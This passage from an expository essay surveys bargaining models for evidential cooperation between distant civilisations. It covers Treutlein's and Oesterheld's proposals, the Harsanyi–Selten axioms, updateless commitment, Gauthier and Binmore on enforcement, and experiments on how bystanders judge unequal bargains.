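Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models this as a bargaining problem. The n players are civilisations in separate regions that cannot reach one another. A player's type specifies its values and how much it can do for its own values and those of others. The players share a prior over types. Each then learns only its own type and updates on it, so a player of type t assigns probability P(t′ | t) to any other player having type t′.

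The players bargain over a policy that says what each type will do. Let u(t′, t) be the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t under the policy. To a player of type t, the policy is worth

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) · u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all the types t′. The first term is what the player does for itself, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else. Each policy therefore has one value for each type. At the disagreement point, every type works only for itself.

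The number of players can determine whether cooperating is better than working alone. In an example adapted from Treutlein, there are two equally common types. Each civilisation can produce either 3 units for its own type or 2 units for each type, and all of them make the same choice. With one other civilisation, each expects 2 + 2 = 4 units from cooperating and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from working alone. With nine others, each expects 2 + 18 = 20 from cooperating and 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 from working alone.

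A player can also lose the gains from trade because its own type tells it something about the other players. If it concludes that most of them share its type, it expects to have few trading partners. The table shows how much a player gains from a deal, compared with no deal, when there are very many players and two types.

| Share of the others that each player expects to be like itself | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
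|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

*The last column gives each player a billion units of resources.*

The square-root column shows Armstrong's double decrease. With logarithmic utility, the first few units that a partner devotes to your values are worth so much that trade continues even when partners are scarce.

Treutlein also asks whether players would keep to such a deal with nobody to enforce it. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each player treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices and, given that evidence, has no better choice. He proves that any policy that gives every type at least as much as working alone can be such an equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore hold without enforcement, but the result rules out so few deals that the players need some other way to choose one.

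### A sum or a bargain

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. If each gave extra weight to its own values, it would sometimes take 10 units for itself when it could have given someone else 11. The others would do the same, and everyone would end up with less.

The weights are harder to settle. Oesterheld sees some appeal in Harsanyi's equal weights, especially for updateless agents, but equal weights require a common scale for the utilities. One could set that scale by giving everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best a 1. He objects that a millionaire in a compromise with a beggar would then spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. He would rather choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure that gain. He also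 finds it promising to rescale the utilities to have equal variance (a measure of spread).

Treutlein replies with an example. Player 1 can do player 2 a favour that lowers player 1's utility by 1 and raises player 2's by 3. Player 2 has no favour to offer, since its only other action hurts them both. The two players' utilities have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so rescaling by variance counts them equally. The sum is then highest if player 1 does the favour, which leaves it 1 worse off than with no deal. The Nash bargaining solution rules this out, because it allows only deals that are at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point. Treutlein therefore prefers it, and also thinks that agents in different places are likely to arrive at it independently, since it is simple and follows from plausible axioms.

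He adds that even updateless agents would refuse a compromise that made them worse off, because they too can judge it by their prior. That is true, but which compromises those are is still an open question. Suppose player 1's prior gives it an even chance of being player 2, and it cares equally about how it would fare in both positions. Doing the favour is then worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1, so player 1 would agree to it. In Treutlein's model, each type updates on what it is before bargaining, so no type gives something up for the sake of a type it might have been.

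### Harsanyi and Selten's axioms

Treutlein takes his version of the Nash solution from a 1972 paper by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who studied two players unsure of each other's type. Five of their axioms carry over from ordinary bargaining. Four are essentially Nash's conditions applied to types: the deal is Pareto-optimal, and it doesn't change if someone relabels the parties, rescales their utilities or removes options the parties would not have chosen. The fifth is that every type does at least as well as it would without a deal.

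The other two axioms concern the prior. If someone splits the type "strong" into "strong and left-handed" and "strong and right-handed", and handedness affects nothing, each new type must get what the old one got. If the same deal is the solution under two different priors, it must also be the solution under any mixture of them.

Harsanyi and Selten showed that the only rule that meets all seven conditions maximises the product of the types' gains, with each gain raised to the type's prior probability. The exponents come from the axiom about dividing types. Without them, strong types would gain bargaining power whenever someone subdivided them further. Treutlein also considers the exponents fair in advance, since a more probable type will tend to occupy more universes. He thinks the result should extend from two players to many, but has not proved it.

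The prior serves only as a weight in this rule, a much smaller role than it has behind a veil. With even odds the bargaining powers are equal, so if "strong" and "weak" bargain over the pot as separate types, they again split it 86/14.

### What the strong party will accept

Now let the parties choose behind the veil, but add a participation constraint that applies once each knows its position. The strong party will then stay only if it gets at least the 60 units it could secure alone, and the best such split from behind the veil is 60/40. It is worth

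½√60 + ½√40 = 7.04

to each party, compared with 7.07 for the even split. That difference is worth about half a unit out of 100. The table shows how the cost rises with the strong party's outside option.

| What the strong party can get alone | Best split it will accept | Expected utility behind the veil | Worth the same as this many units for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 50/50 | 7.07 | 50 |
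| 60 | 60/40 | 7.04 | 49.5 |
| 80 | 80/20 | 6.71 | 45 |
| 95 | 95/5 | 5.99 | 36 |

So in the running example, the constraint itself poses little risk to the weak party. A much greater risk is that the strong party treats its 60 units as the starting point for a negotiation over the other 40, because Nash's formula then leaves the weak party with 14 units instead of 40.

With more than two parties, a subgroup may also leave the agreement. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of three players gets 3 by working alone. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and player 3, but player 3 can do little for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.3 each and player 3 about 5.7. All three do better than they would alone, but players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating without player 3.

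In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can drop their separate projects for a joint one. This raises each of their payoffs from 5 to 8 but lowers player 3's from 15 to 5, because player 3 benefited from the separate projects. No deal can both keep player 3 at 15 and stop players 1 and 2 from leaving together. He takes this as a strong argument against using "everyone works alone" as the disagreement point.

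### What is lost by learning too early

The economists Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson named two standards of efficiency in 1983. A policy is *ex ante efficient* if, before anyone knows their type, no other feasible policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. It is *interim efficient* if, once each party knows its own type, no other feasible policy would be better for one type of any party without being worse for another type. Every ex ante efficient policy is also interim efficient, because a change that helped some types and hurt none would also help on average, but some interim efficient policies are not ex ante efficient.

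Dividing the 100 units 80/20 in favour of whoever is strong is interim efficient, because any other split would hurt either the strong party or the weak one. But it is not ex ante efficient, because before learning their positions both parties would prefer a 50/50 split, which gives each an expected utility of 7.07 rather than 6.71. Once they know their positions, the strong party will block a change to 50/50, and neither party can offer the other anything that would make the change acceptable to both.

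Oesterheld gives an example with a larger loss. Two agents will each get two buttons for a cake machine, one that sends some cake to themselves and one that sends 20% more to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If they settle now on maximizing an equally weighted sum of their utilities, both will send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more.

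Let the smaller amount be one unit, and let a unit be worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to an agent who doesn't. If both flavours are equally likely, each agent expects 2.2 from this plan and 1.5 from feeding itself. Suppose instead that, before agreeing on anything, they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 will refuse the plan because it would get nothing. The two might still agree to press the buttons for each other, so that each does 20% better than alone, but before they know the flavour, each expects only 1.8 from that agreement.

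Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit to being updateless, and that news of this kind can harm those that haven't. He doubts the problem will often be serious for cooperation across a universe, because an agent would have to know a great deal about distant places to tell that the compromise was bad for it overall.

A further problem arises if each party's strength is private, because a weak party facing the 60/40 rule would then gain 20 units by pretending to be strong. Holmström and Myerson allow for this by requiring that nobody gain from lying about their type.

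### Whether the strong party should stay

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier derives morality from a bargain between self-interested people who know their own talents and advantages. His strong party is therefore not bound by an agreement it would have made in ignorance, and he would not expect it to accept less than it could get alone. In a bargain between two people, Gauthier's rule has each give up the same fraction of the most they could have hoped to gain. This splits the pot about 84/16.

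Gauthier, however, excludes from a party's bargaining strength anything it gained by making others worse off than they would have been on their own. Suppose each party would have had 30 units if they had never met, and the strong party's 60 includes 30 that it can seize from the weak one. Gauthier's bargain then starts from 30 each and ends in a 50/50 split.

Gauthier's bargainers also keep their agreements when they would gain by breaking them, because people who can recognise a cheat won't cooperate with one. Updateless agents keep their agreements in such cases too. But Gauthier's bargain, like Rawls's, never took place. You would have promised to sing every time a bell rang if someone had offered you enough money, but nobody did, so you have no reason to sing. Gauthier answered in 2013 that living by the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary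 association. That is a good reason for someone who wants to live in such a society, but Gauthier meant to persuade people who care only about themselves.

In his chapter *Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls*, in the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, the economist Ken Binmore keeps the veil but holds that a deal struck behind it has value only if each party will still honor it after returning to its real position. The even split of the pot does not meet this condition.

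He also argues that the choice between Harsanyi and Rawls depends on whether anyone outside can enforce the deal. In the earlier example, the parties choose between a 70/30 split and 40 units each, and we can assume that neither gets anything alone. If an authority will enforce the result of a coin toss for the larger share, they should choose the 70/30 gamble, which is Harsanyi's answer. Without an authority, whoever loses the toss can demand to go back behind the veil and toss again. Only Rawls's answer, 40 each, gives neither party a reason to ask for another toss.

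Harsanyi also worried about enforcement, and in his chapter of the same book he warned that policies based on maximin might be extreme enough to start a civil war. The editors respond that economists have often used maximin to design taxes without extreme results. Incentives protect the rich better than an army would, because people's responses to them limit how much a government can take.

Two updateless agents would not need an authority to enforce their agreement, because neither would ask for a second toss. If Binmore is right about enforcement, they should reach Harsanyi's answer. Binmore doubts that humans can bind themselves in this way.

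On the updateless view, a strong party should stay in the 50/50 deal if its prior ever gave it a fair chance of being weak. The 60 units it could get by leaving are no more relevant than the 100 it could save by refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. But 50/50 is only slightly better than 60/40, so this argument works only if the partner is very reliable. When A is strong, the even split gives it √60 − √50, or 0.67, less utility than 60/40. When A is weak, the even split gives it √50 − √40, or 0.75, more, but only if B's policy mirrors its own. With an even prior, A should prefer 50/50 only if it is more than about 90% sure that B's policy does mirror its own. An updateless agent with ordinary doubts about its partner would do better to offer 60/40, which the strong party would accept even if it were not updateless.

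Distant civilisations are a harder case because a type includes values as well as strength. An art lover's prior may have included the possibility of being poor, but it probably never included caring about suffering instead of art. Treutlein mentions that people disagree about whether players should update on their own type. He has them update so that his model can include players with different beliefs, but this choice doesn't settle the disagreement.

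### How outsiders judge unequal bargains

Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people with no stake in the outcome to judge the morally best way to divide a fixed amount between two parties, one of them better placed than the other. In one study the parties faced a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with a third party instead. In both, the judgements overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and classic bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the money came as a donation, so that nobody had to agree to the split, participants instead favoured equality or the worse-off party. Another version of the work, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants.

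*Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries, so the result seems unlikely to reflect only one culture's habits.

In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five experiments with 3,025 Americans, using everyday favours instead of money. In one scenario, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so he is in the weaker position. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go down, and the researchers randomly varied which man asked. Across the scenarios, participants judged both asking and refusing to be less appropriate when the weaker party did it.

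People might instead make these judgements because they believe that whoever gains most from a joint task should do the unpleasant part, which would also mean that Frank should go down the well. In Le Pargneux and Cushman's experiments, it mattered who was stronger but not by how much, whereas in the studies of money, a bargaining model needs the size of the advantage to predict a split. The difference may come from the tasks, since two people can divide money in any proportion but only one of them can climb down a well.

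Outsiders might also favour the strong party to help the weak one. If the strong party would walk away from 50/50 but accept 60/40, someone who cares about the weak party should recommend 60/40, because the weak party gets nothing without a deal. This concern doesn't justify giving the strong party more than 60%. An experiment would show that people think strength itself deserves a reward only if they recommended more for the strong party than it needs to stay.
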